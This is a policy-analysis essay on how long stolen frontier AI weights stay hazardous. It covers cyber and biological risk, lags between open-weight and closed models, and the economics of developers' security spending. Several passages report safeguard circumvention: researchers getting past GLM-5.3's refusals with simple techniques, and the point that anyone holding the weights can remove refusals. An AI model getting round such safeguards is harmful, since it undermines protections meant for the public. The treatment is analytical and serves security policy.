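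Flaws that attackers exploit in unsupported software and that will never be fixed may be less common than people think. *The Backport Myth* (Bissett, 2026) checked about 98 likely cases against the makers' notices and rejected roughly 88 percent, mostly because the maker had quietly issued a fix. Microsoft has likewise extended free security updates for Windows 10, which were due to end in October 2025, to October 2027. By September 2026, the website's list *Exploited & Unpatchable* had 23 confirmed entries in 18 products. That is a minimum, because the list includes only flaws in CISA's catalogue that the site could verify. Even when a fix exists, some devices, such as forgotten routers, may never receive it.

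Ee and Kraprayoon are more worried about organisations than products. Hospitals, water companies and port authorities often run old systems that they can't easily switch off for an update, and they struggle to hire security staff. Many have avoided serious harm because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets, but a capable model makes such attackers less scarce. Hardware flaws are rare but can last even longer, since the affected machines may remain in service for decades.

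These systems are the best argument that cyber hazard lasts as long as biological hazard. They are a weaker argument for guarding one particular old checkpoint, because instructions for attacking a flaw that has been known for five years are often public, and a free model can help with the rest. A stolen model is most useful to an attacker when it can find new flaws in old devices that free models can't find.

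Owners can also protect old systems by disconnecting vulnerable machines from the internet, requiring a second proof of identity at login, or keeping records that reveal an intruder. Anthropic recommends measures like these because they don't depend on any single patch arriving in time.

### Fraud and deception

Software updates don't stop people from believing convincing messages, so a stolen model that can impersonate a manager or keep up a romance scam will be able to do so for as long as people can be fooled.

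The defences are mostly changes in procedure, such as calling a known number before sending money, but AI can also help. At one bank in Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone had broken into a customer's email and made fake phone calls. This is a single case reported by the company that sells the model, and it doesn't show how often such attempts succeed elsewhere.

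Fraud is nevertheless a poor reason to keep strong security around an old checkpoint. Free models already write fluent messages in many languages, and a fraudster gains little from a slightly better model. The stolen file remains useful for fraud, but it probably adds little to the existing hazard, even just after the theft.

### Adding the parts together

An estimate for a whole checkpoint must combine targets that become safer at very different rates. Suppose that 60 percent of its initial cyber hazard comes from well-maintained software, 25 percent from systems that people rarely update, and 15 percent from fraud. Suppose also that the hazard from well-maintained software falls as in the model where defenders fix half of the flaws each quarter and new code adds 100. The hazard from rarely updated systems halves every three years as people replace old equipment, and the hazard from fraud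 stays constant. The shares are invented, and the table treats hazard as proportional to the number of flaws, an assumption that favors defenders.

| Source of hazard | At the theft | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-maintained software | 60 | 15 | 12 | 12 |
| Rarely updated systems | 25 | 20 | 13 | 2 |
| Fraud and deception | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 40 | 29 |

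Half of the hazard disappears in the first year, but the next 10 percentage points take two years, so a single half-life would be misleading. If developers caught nine tenths of new flaws before release, well-maintained software would contribute about 1 percentage point after three years instead of 12. The experts Axios interviewed expect AI to help attackers more than defenders for two or three years, then to favour defenders in the long run. A cautious owner could therefore assume that the hazard does not fall in the first two years.

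The figure for well-maintained software is the easiest to check. Whenever the owner retests the checkpoint, it could also have the model search current versions of the most widely used programs for flaws, then count the confirmed ones that nobody has fixed. For the second figure, the owner would need data from governments or security companies on how many old systems are still connected to the internet.

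## Finding when the same capability becomes free to download

A stolen checkpoint adds little danger once anyone can download an equally capable model. This is the main objection to the claim that stolen weights stay dangerous permanently. By this argument, the added danger declines over time, as commercial value does, and recent measurements suggest this happens within months.

In the earlier biology example, a checkpoint added 0.1 percentage points a year to the chance of a catastrophe, which came to just under 0.5 points over all time if defences halved the yearly chance every three years. The total would fall to about 0.06 points, roughly an eighth as much, if an equally capable free model appeared after seven months, and to 0.24 points if it took three years.

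### Counting the months

Researchers estimate the open-weight lag by comparing benchmark scores. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between each open-weight model's release and the first day a public closed model had scored as well or better on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because another 29 days had passed. Several earlier flagship models were roughly two to six months behind at release, including DeepSeek-R1 at 130 days.

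The lag at release is more useful to someone guarding a checkpoint, because the wait for a free equivalent ends when the open-weight model is released. But the lag can be shorter than that wait. Suppose that closed models score 100 in January and 120 in June, and that an open-weight model scores 105 in August. By Raschka's method, the open-weight model is two months behind, because the June model was the first closed model to pass 105. Yet the January model had no free equivalent for seven months, and the June model still has none.

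Something similar happened to GPT-5. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the best models by an average of four months since January, measured on its own general index. In the scores published with that estimate, GPT-5 reached 150 points in August 2025, and the first open-weight models at about that level, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, came out in April 2026. GPT-5 was ahead of every free model for about eight months, twice the average lag. That figure is rough because the scores are uncertain by several points. Still, an owner who had relied on the average could have relaxed security much too early.

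It isn't clear whether the general lag is shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's research, gives an average of around three months in October 2025, slightly less than in May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from METR's data on how long a task a model can complete. Closed models double that length about every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that they can handle tasks

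$$2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$$

times as long as open-weight models can. Mozilla also puts the doubling time for open-weight models at only 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. That seems unlikely to me as a forecast, since closed developers would have to keep to their old pace while their rivals overtook them.

### Why the cyber figures differ

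In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking by comparing models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

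AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

Three months later, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave Epoch AI's estimate of the lag for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Mantell and Stewart (2026) list the scores behind the estimate in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

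The lag looks longer than in July because Epoch AI counted back from October, more than a month after the weights of GLM-5.3 came out, while AISI counted back from each model's release. Counted from release, Epoch AI's figure would be roughly five months, well within AISI's range.

Estimates differ on whether open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), put the model's overall capability level with GPT-5.2, from six months earlier, and its hacking level with Claude Opus 4.6, from four months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag by four months in general and six to seven in hacking. The estimates cover different models and periods, but the choice of tests probably matters too, as CAISI's individual scores suggest. All figures in the table are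 percentages, and the last column gives the best result among Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|
| High-school competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 98.6 | 100.0 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 95.5 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 75.3 | 89.6 |
| Difficult hacking exercises (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 70.5 |
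| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 80.1 |
| Building attacks on a browser component (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 57.2 |

All the models now get nearly everything right on the mathematics test, so it hardly separates them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that it is a mistake to measure every generation of models with one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits models from a particular era. An index with many old tests can make the gap look smaller than it is.

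PortBench is also a private test, so developers can't train on its questions. Z.ai had ranked GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. So an open-weight developer's own scores are a poor reason to stop guarding a checkpoint.

### The average lag and the lag in one hazard

The argument that stolen weights don't stay dangerous forever holds only if the free model matches the stolen one at the dangerous task, and some free models that look nearly equal overall are worse at it.

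Kimi K3, for example, was only 95 days behind at release by Raschka's measure. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a large gap on ExploitBench. This test gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent and Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best American models achieved it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 on none.

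The testers had switched off the American models' external safeguards, which makes the comparison more relevant to theft because a thief would also run the model without them. In July 2026, someone with stolen weights from one of those models could have done things that no free model in these tests could do.

Long attacks showed a similar gap. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.2 on short technical tasks and on scenarios with many dependent stages. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) places the model in a similar range to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 overall, but GLM-5.2 completed none of the multi-stage scenarios, and the other two did better on them. It often got through the early stages but failed to build on that progress in the later ones.

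These gaps narrowed within weeks. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, and in the company's own tests it scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0 for Claude Mythos 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai had only trained GLM-5.2 further, using the same architecture. Irregular later found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). A single free release can therefore remove much of a stolen checkpoint's large advantage in one dangerous skill.

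It is harder to say when the advantage has gone completely. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's had arrived, but GLM-5.3 was five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cyber index. Both can be right, because a free model may be able to build complete attacks but do so less often, or against fewer targets, than Mythos Preview. The free model may be good enough for an attacker who needs to get into any one of a thousand companies, while the stolen model could still be worth having for a state agency that wants to get into one well-defended ministry.

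Refusals make little difference to the comparison, because anyone with the weights can remove them. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests, though they work for Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer.

### Less certainty in biology

AISI warns that its cyber results don't support conclusions about other capabilities, and there is much less evidence on how far open-weight models trail in biology. The safety organisation SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark.

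This suggests that the lag in biology may also be short. But SaferAI's tasks measure what a model can do at a computer, and the 2025 laboratory trial showed that such results can be a poor guide to practical success. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial comparing an open-weight model with a closed one. A free model might answer virology questions as well as a stolen one but be worse at working out why an experiment failed, which is the help a skilled team may most need.

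Getting the date wrong also has worse consequences in biology than in hacking. Guarding a checkpoint for an extra year costs money, but dropping protection a year early could expose people to a pathogen for which they have no vaccine. So it makes sense to demand better evidence in biology that a freely downloadable model matches the checkpoint, and to assume a longer lag until that evidence exists.

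### The time that a theft takes away

Open-weight models catch up partly because any given level of capability gets cheaper to reach. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the computing power to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later another company offered to match the model for about a tenth of that. The paper concludes that limiting access to dangerous capabilities will work less well over time as costs fall and models are leaked or stolen.

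Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, makes the same point by distinguishing the best models at any moment from a fixed level of capability. A government may be able to track the few companies that can build the best models. But the level of skill a model needs to help a novice attack a power grid is fixed, and more people can afford to build such a model every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch everyone with a large enough garden.

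Toner's alternative is to use the delay, which Toner calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments could help hospitals and power companies improve their security, or pay for DNA screening and stocks of protective equipment. Delaying the spread of the capability or predicting it earlier would lengthen the buffer. Securing the weights helps delay that spread, so Toner's argument against permanent restriction is compatible with guarding a checkpoint very strongly for a limited time.

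A theft ends the buffer early for whoever has the copy. Let $L$ be the open-weight lag in months, counted from the closed model's release, and let $a$ be the number of months between the release and the theft. The theft then brings misuse forward by

$$\max(0,\; L-a)$$

months. If the theft happens before the release, $a$ is negative, and the thief gains those extra months too. The table uses seven months, the top of AISI's range, along with a shorter and a longer lag.

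| When the theft happens | 4-month lag | 7-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months before release | 10 | 13 | 18 |
| At release | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| 3 months after release | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 12 months after release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a seven-month lag, a thief who steals the weights six months before release has almost twice as long before the capability is free to download as one who steals them on release day. The harm could more than double, because during the extra months, people outside the company may not know the capability exists. They can't test their software with the unreleased model or prepare for attacks they don't know to expect.

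If the lag really was seven months, a theft a year after release doesn't make the capability available any sooner. But the zeros in the table assume that a free model had matched the stolen checkpoint in the relevant skill by the time of the theft. GPT-5 had no free equivalent for about eight months, so a thief who took its weights seven months after release would still have gained a month. The wait for a free equivalent could be much longer if the stolen model were unusually strong in virology.

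The calculation also leaves out differences in people's ability to run a free model. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, so running it takes far more computing power than a home computer has. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware trailed the best models by up to a year. This second delay matters for amateurs who want to work privately on their own machines, but much less for thieves who could run a stolen frontier model, since they already have the hardware for the largest free ones.

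### When open developers hold back

The lag depends on some companies choosing to publish their best weights, and they could stop. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind in December 2026, compared with 93 for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their strongest models, the general lag could jump to roughly double its current length. An owner who expected a free equivalent in three months would then need to guard their checkpoint for at least six.

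Developers of open models can also delay releasing the weights of dangerous ones. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 as a hosted service and planned to hold back the weights for about two weeks so that selected security partners could test them. That is short compared with the months it takes to repair software, but a developer that found something more alarming could wait longer or never publish the weights.

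Open developers might also remove dangerous material from their training data. A model that never learned advanced virology in pretraining would be hard to improve in that area later (see the section on capabilities). Free models could then match closed ones at programming but stay years behind in virology, and a stolen checkpoint that had learned the material would keep its marginal hazard during those years.

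However, this would require nearly every capable open developer to be careful. Bernardi and colleagues expect some developers to release models without safeguards even if some countries require them. Some developers will probably skip filtering too. The date when a dangerous capability becomes free to download therefore depends on the least cautious company that can develop it. An owner can't predict that date from more careful companies' promises, and would do better to test each important new open-weight model on the dangerous tasks.

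### Models that stay inside the company

The measurements above all compare open-weight models with closed models that people outside the company can use or test. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*).

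For a model like that, the published lag is much shorter than the thief's lead. Suppose a company does not release a model, the first comparable public model appears nine months later, and open-weight models take another seven months to match that public model. Someone who steals the internal model on its first day has a sixteen-month lead.

The last seven months of that estimate may be too short, because competitors can't train on the answers of a model that nobody outside the company can use. They would have to reach the capability by themselves or wait for someone to release a model that has it. If open-weight models rely heavily on distillation to catch up, keeping a model internal slows the spread of its capabilities, as long as its weights are secure.

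Outsiders such as AISI and Epoch AI can't measure how far free models trail an unreleased model they have never tested. The owner has to make that comparison, and should count from the date the capability first appeared inside the company. A model that a company retires without ever selling could still have a long lead over free models, even though it would not appear in a list of product launches.

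### When the stolen copy becomes the free one

If a thief publishes the weights, the right comparison is with the free models that would have existed without the theft. Counting the stolen model itself among the freely available tools would make its marginal hazard appear to fall to zero on the day the leak did most to increase access. If the first equally capable free model would have arrived seven months later, the leak gave everyone with enough hardware a seven-month start.

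People disagree about how bad this would be. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisited an earlier claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Claude Mythos in April. Lambert had expected more cyberattacks, but "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". The main evidence was that GLM-5.3, which had reached a similar level, had been public for over a month without much visible change. After a wave of serious software flaws in October, Lambert largely stood by the argument but was nervous and doubted that "fine" was the right word.

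GLM-5.3 is weaker evidence for this than it looks. By the time its weights came out, the organisations in Project Glasswing had spent months using Mythos Preview to find flaws. In April, anyone with the model could still have found those flaws first. Even if the release of GLM-5.3 was harmless, that doesn't show it would have been harmless before those months of work.

Lambert makes a good point that a software flaw does not necessarily lead to real damage. Epoch AI's attack on Firefox worked only on people who visited a website the attacker had prepared. A public leak would also have given the model to volunteer software maintainers outside Glasswing. A secret theft wouldn't help them, because only the thief can use the copy. But it also reaches fewer attackers, so a leak would probably lead to more ordinary crime, while a secret theft could be worse for a hostile state's targets.

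A leak could also bring free equivalents of the owner's newer models sooner than past lags suggest. An open developer with the weights could train on the model's answers without usage limits or bans, or build its next release directly on the stolen file.

### Using the next release as an excuse

Strong security is worthwhile even if a free model will match a developer's checkpoint in a few months, because the checkpoint adds most to the danger during those months. By the time they are over, the developer has a newer checkpoint that no free model has matched. If a company releases a model every three months and free models take seven months to catch up, it always has two or three unmatched checkpoints worth stealing, even though each file's marginal hazard falls over time.

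The argument becomes more persuasive, and more harmful, when several developers make it at once. Suppose that three companies have equally dangerous models, that each has a 50 percent chance of losing its weights before a free equivalent appears, and that one theft is enough to do all the damage. The chance of at least one theft is

$$1-0.5^3 = 87.5\%$$

If one company makes its security perfect and the others change nothing, the chance falls only to 75 percent. Each company can truthfully say that perfecting its own security would reduce the risk by just 12.5 percentage points. But if all three did it, they would remove the full 87.5 points. Open developers can use the same reasoning when they decide whether to publish, since someone else may soon publish an equal model or have one stolen.

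An expected release should therefore count for much less than an existing one, because it may come late, be weaker at the dangerous task, or never come. The EU code's exemption at least compares a checkpoint with models that are already free to download. An owner can make the same comparison for each hazard by running the best free model and the old checkpoint on the same tests, with equally good harnesses and the same computing time. If the checkpoint still succeeds at dangerous tasks where the free model fails, it still poses a marginal hazard, even if free models should have caught up by now based on the average lag.

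## Comparing the developer's reason to pay for security with society's

A developer deciding what to spend on protecting a checkpoint will think mainly about its own losses from a theft, but a theft can also hurt people with no stake in the company. RAND made this distinction in 2024, noting that developers have always had a commercial motive to secure their models and that a risk to national security adds the interests of the wider public. The commercial motive fades as the model's earnings fall, so a company can have little reason to protect a file whose theft could still seriously harm the public.

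### How much security is worth buying

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a firm should spend on protecting valuable information. The firm in their model already has some security and is deciding how much to add. Let $q$ be the chance of a theft if it adds nothing, and $D$ the loss if the theft happens, so that the expected loss is $qD$. Spending $z$ lowers the chance of theft to $S(z)$, and the firm gains

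$$\big(q - S(z)\big)\,D - z$$

Each extra dollar spent on security reduces the firm's expected loss by less than the one before. The firm should stop when another dollar would reduce that loss by only a dollar, which happens well before theft becomes impossible.

The stopping point depends on how well the spending works. One of the two formulas that Gordon and Loeb studied is

$$S(z) = \frac{q}{(1+\alpha z)^{\beta}}$$

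where larger values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ mean more effective spending. If $\beta$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is 1 per $100 million, the first $100 million halves the chance of theft, and $300 million cuts it to a quarter. Under this formula, the best amount to spend is never more than a fraction

$$\left(\frac{\beta}{\beta+1}\right)^{\beta+1}$$

of the expected loss. That is 25 percent when $\beta$ is 1 and 30 percent when it is 2. As $\beta$ grows, the fraction approaches $1/e$, or about 37 percent. The other formula has the same upper limit, so a firm in either case should spend at most 37 percent of its expected loss, and often much less.

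This limit holds only if the firm can buy security in small amounts, with no fixed cost, and everything happens in a single period. The firm must also be risk-neutral, which means it would pay up to $10 million to remove a 1 percent chance of losing $1 billion. Gordon and Loeb left open whether other formulas would give the same limit, and economists have since found some under which a firm could justify spending almost the whole expected loss.

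The model also isn't meant for catastrophic losses or national and public assets. A society that particularly wants to avoid disasters should spend more than a risk-neutral firm would, so the model probably gives too low a budget for a checkpoint that could help start a pandemic. The model is still useful for comparing two budgets, because the same percentage applies to both and cancels out.

Gordon and Loeb's later extension, written with Lucyshyn and Zhou in 2015, adds harm to other people. The upper limit on what the firm should spend, from society's point of view, becomes

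$$\frac{q\,(D_{\text{private}} + D_{\text{external}})}{e}$$

A firm that ignores the external harm will stop at or below $q\,D_{\text{private}}/e$.

### A worked example

Suppose that the theft of a new checkpoint would cost its developer $1 billion and everyone else $2 billion, and that the chance of theft is 50 percent unless the developer spends more on security. These figures are invented. The developer's loss falls by 3.2 log points a year as the checkpoint ages, which is the central depreciation rate for a frontier model. The table treats each date as a separate decision, with the same 50 percent chance of theft, and gives the most that would be worth spending to prevent it, in millions of dollars. The last column assumes that free equivalent models remove nine tenths of the harm to others after month seven.

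| Time since release | Private loss | Private ceiling | Social ceiling, harm persists | Social ceiling, free equivalents after month 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 1,000 | 184 | 552 | 552 |
| 3 months | 449 | 83 | 451 | 451 |
| 6 months | 202 | 37 | 405 | 405 |
| 9 months | 91 | 17 | 385 | 53 |
| 12 months | 41 | 7.5 | 375 | 44 |

At release, the social ceiling is three times the private one. After a year, it is 50 times the private one if the harm persists, and about six times if free models have caught up. In practice, the drop after month seven would be more gradual, because a thief who takes the file in month six gains only a month's lead over everyone else.

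The best amounts to spend are below these ceilings. If the first $100 million halves the chance of theft, as in the formula above, the developer should spend $124 million at release for its own benefit, or $287 million for society's. After a year, the developer should add nothing for its own benefit, since the first dollar would save it only about 20 cents. For society's benefit, it should spend $219 million if the harm persists, but only about $10 million if free equivalents exist.

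Spending more than the ceilings can be worthwhile when security comes only in large packages. Suppose a single upgrade costs $400 million and cuts the chance of theft from 50 to 5 percent. At release it would save the developer an expected $450 million, so it is worth buying even though it costs more than twice the private ceiling. A year later it would save the developer only $18 million, but it would still save the developer and everyone else a combined $918 million if the harm persists, or $108 million if free equivalents exist. Moving up one of the security levels is probably this kind of purchase, because half of an isolated network protects very little.

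### How much depends on the revenue figure

The 3.2 log points measure market share, but among frontier versions that stayed on sale for a year, the median version's revenue fell by only 8 percent. The choice of measure greatly changes the private budget, so the next table gives the ceilings after a year, in millions of dollars, for four estimates of the remaining private loss.

| Private loss left after a year | Private ceiling | Social ceiling, harm persists | Social ceiling, free equivalents |
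|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (market share only) | 7.5 | 375 | 44 |
| 12% (market growing 3-fold a year) | 22 | 390 | 59 |
| 18% (market growing 4.5-fold) | 33 | 401 | 70 |
| 92% (revenue of surviving versions) | 169 | 537 | 206 |

If the private loss really fell by only 8 percent, the gap would hardly widen in the first year. The social ceiling would be 3.2 times the private one if the harm persists, but only 1.2 times if free equivalents are available. In the second case, the developer's own interest would justify nearly all the protection the old checkpoint needed.

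The 92 percent reflects the marketplace's unusually fast growth, so the two middle rows are more realistic for a large company. In those rows, the social ceiling is 12 to 18 times the private one if the harm persists, and two to three times if it doesn't. The loss could also fall faster than in the first row. Zhang and colleagues followed 89 versions with published retirement dates, and the median version fell to a tenth of its peak share 5.5 months after release and to a hundredth after 12 months. A private loss of 1 percent would give a ceiling of less than $2 million.

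The $1 billion starting figure is probably more doubtful than the rate of decline. By the earlier profit estimates, it is all the profit that a model with revenue of about $3 billion a year has left to earn, so the thief would have to take every customer to cause a loss that large. If the thief took a tenth of them, the private loss at release would be $100 million. The ceilings would then be $18 million for the developer and $386 million for society, a 21-fold gap on the first day. Depreciation widens this gap, but most of it exists because thieves are bad at selling models.

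Adding the full private loss to the external harm may overstate society's loss, because when customers leave the developer for a cheaper stolen copy, the developer's lost profit is partly their gain. Excluding the private loss entirely would lower the social ceiling at release from $552 million to $368 million. But that would understate society's loss, because developers who expect theft to take their profits will invest less in new models. After a year, the choice makes little difference, since nearly all the remaining harm is external.

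### What the newest model does for the old one

The same staff, network and access controls usually protect several checkpoints, so security bought for the newest model can also protect older ones. In the example, a new checkpoint justifies private spending of up to $184 million, and a year-old checkpoint on the same systems gets that protection for little or no extra money. For the older checkpoint, $184 million is more than the $44 million ceiling that applies if free equivalents exist, but less than half of the $375 million ceiling that applies if the harm persists.

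Gordon and Loeb didn't model a single investment that protects several sets of information. *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction*, a multi-period version of their model, addresses a related problem by treating security systems as assets that last for several years. This lowers the systems' yearly cost and raises the efficient amount of protection. The assumption seems right for AI developers, whose security systems can outlast the models they were bought to protect.

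The benefit lasts only while the old file stays on the well-protected systems, and there may be copies elsewhere. For example, according to Zhang and colleagues, Microsoft's cloud service normally retires a model version 18 months after launch, so a copy there needs protection long after most customers have moved on. If a developer moves an old checkpoint to cheaper storage, the checkpoint's own revenue becomes the only commercial reason to protect it, and the numbers in the first table apply again.

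### Reputation, customers and rules

A theft can also damage the developer's reputation, and this loss doesn't shrink as the model's sales fall, because news of stolen weights is embarrassing even if the weights are old. Suppose any publicly known theft costs the developer $300 million in lost trust. The private ceiling for a year-old checkpoint then rises from $7.5 million to $63 million, or to $35 million if only half of thefts become public. A developer worried about its reputation also has a reason not to look too hard for thefts that nobody else has noticed.

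Governments can make security profitable in other ways. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who helps lead the effort to write a standard for SL5, proposed giving developers cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations if they reach SL4 or SL5. A government that buys AI services could also require a certain level of security in its contracts. Because these incentives depend on a company's overall security, they would also help protect old checkpoints, provided the conditions cover stored files and not just the model the government is using.

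A legal requirement can have the same effect. In its June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) counts the unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from storing a model. Neither definition depends on whether the model still earns money. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a published American scale of hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards, and independent examiners inside the companies. It takes the idea from nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A scale like this would tie protection to the harm a model could do, though someone would have to reassess old models as defences and free models improved.

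Rules that make every developer improve its security also leave thieves fewer easy targets. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (Farrow and Szanton, 2016) extends the Gordon-Loeb model to account for attackers who switch targets when one becomes harder to breach. If half of the thieves whom one developer keeps out steal an equally dangerous model from a rival, the developer has prevented only half of the external harm it might take credit for.

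### When a company can't pay for the damage

If courts made developers pay for all the harm that followed from stolen weights, developers would have as much reason to pay for security as society does. Farrow and Szanton used legal cases to estimate how much of the harm that security failures cause to others is charged back to the firm. For stolen weights the share would probably be small, because victims would have to show that a particular model contributed to an attack, that the attacker's copy came from the theft, and that better security would have prevented it. The developer would also argue that the criminal is responsible.

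Even a perfect court can't collect more than a company has, so a company that could go bankrupt ignores any damage beyond its assets. The legal scholar Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 article.

This matters most for rare disasters. The $2 billion of external harm in the example could be a certain loss of $2 billion, which a large developer might be able to pay. It could also be a 2 percent chance of a disaster costing $100 billion. Suppose that the developer has assets of $20 billion. After a disaster it could lose at most that, so its expected liability from a theft is

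$$0.02 \times \$20\text{ billion} = \$400\text{ million}$$

instead of $2 billion. Its ceiling for protecting a year-old checkpoint is then $81 million, compared with a social ceiling of $375 million. If the victims had only a one in four chance of winning in court, it would be $26 million. Liability therefore works worst for the hazards that are the best reason to guard an old checkpoint, such as help with a biological weapon.

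Liability works better if the company can avoid paying by meeting a set standard of care. Suppose a court would hold the developer liable only if it had spent less on security than the $219 million that society would want. A developer with assets of $30 billion would do best to comply, even though it could pay for less than a third of the disaster. Its security spending and remaining expected loss would come to about $226 million, compared with $258 million for the cheapest way of falling short. For a developer with assets of $20 billion, falling short would cost only $197 million, so it would do that instead.

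Developers could insure against these claims, and an insurer that checks their security could charge well-protected companies less. But a company that bankruptcy shields has less reason to buy insurance, since the premium would pay for damage it could otherwise leave to the victims. Insurers also limit what they cover. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, has required its cyber policies to exclude losses from state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. So a developer probably can't insure against the worst consequences of a theft, and insurers have no reason to demand security that would prevent losses they don't cover.

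Military contracts may weaken liability further. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* warns that legal protections written for suppliers of traditional weapons can shield AI companies when their models fail, even where they should have foreseen the risk. A government contract may therefore strengthen a developer's security but reduce the developer's fear of being sued.

### Thieves who don't want customers

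Both of the earlier tables assume that a theft costs the developer sales. Someone who steals a model to develop malware or plan an attack has no reason to sell access to it, and would probably avoid doing so because customers might reveal the theft. The developer may then lose nothing unless the public finds out.

Thieves who don't want customers probably make up a larger share of the people who want an old checkpoint, so the estimate of $41 million in private loss after a year is likely too high. If only one in five potential thieves wants customers, the expected private loss falls by another four fifths, and the ceiling drops from $7.5 million to $1.5 million. The external harm doesn't fall with it, and may even be higher than average, because the remaining thieves intend to cause harm.

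### How well laboratories protect their weights

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters couldn't verify the report.

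An outside assessment could easily miss defences that a company keeps secret, so the exact level is uncertain. But Anthropic's own statements are consistent with the assessment. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's risk report says its protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, activist hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer meets that standard, though Faisal notes that Anthropic is investing heavily to reach it.

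The report lists ten controls. For example, two people must approve access to the weights, limits on outgoing data slow the copying of terabyte-sized files, and staff with special privileges must log in again every hour. These are serious measures, but the public version of the report blacks out caveats on six of the ten, so outsiders can't tell how well the controls work.

Gordon and Loeb's second formula helps to explain why a company might concentrate on criminals and leave states for later. If an attack is certain to come and has a chance $v$ of succeeding, spending $z$ lowers that chance to

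$$v^{\alpha z+1}$$

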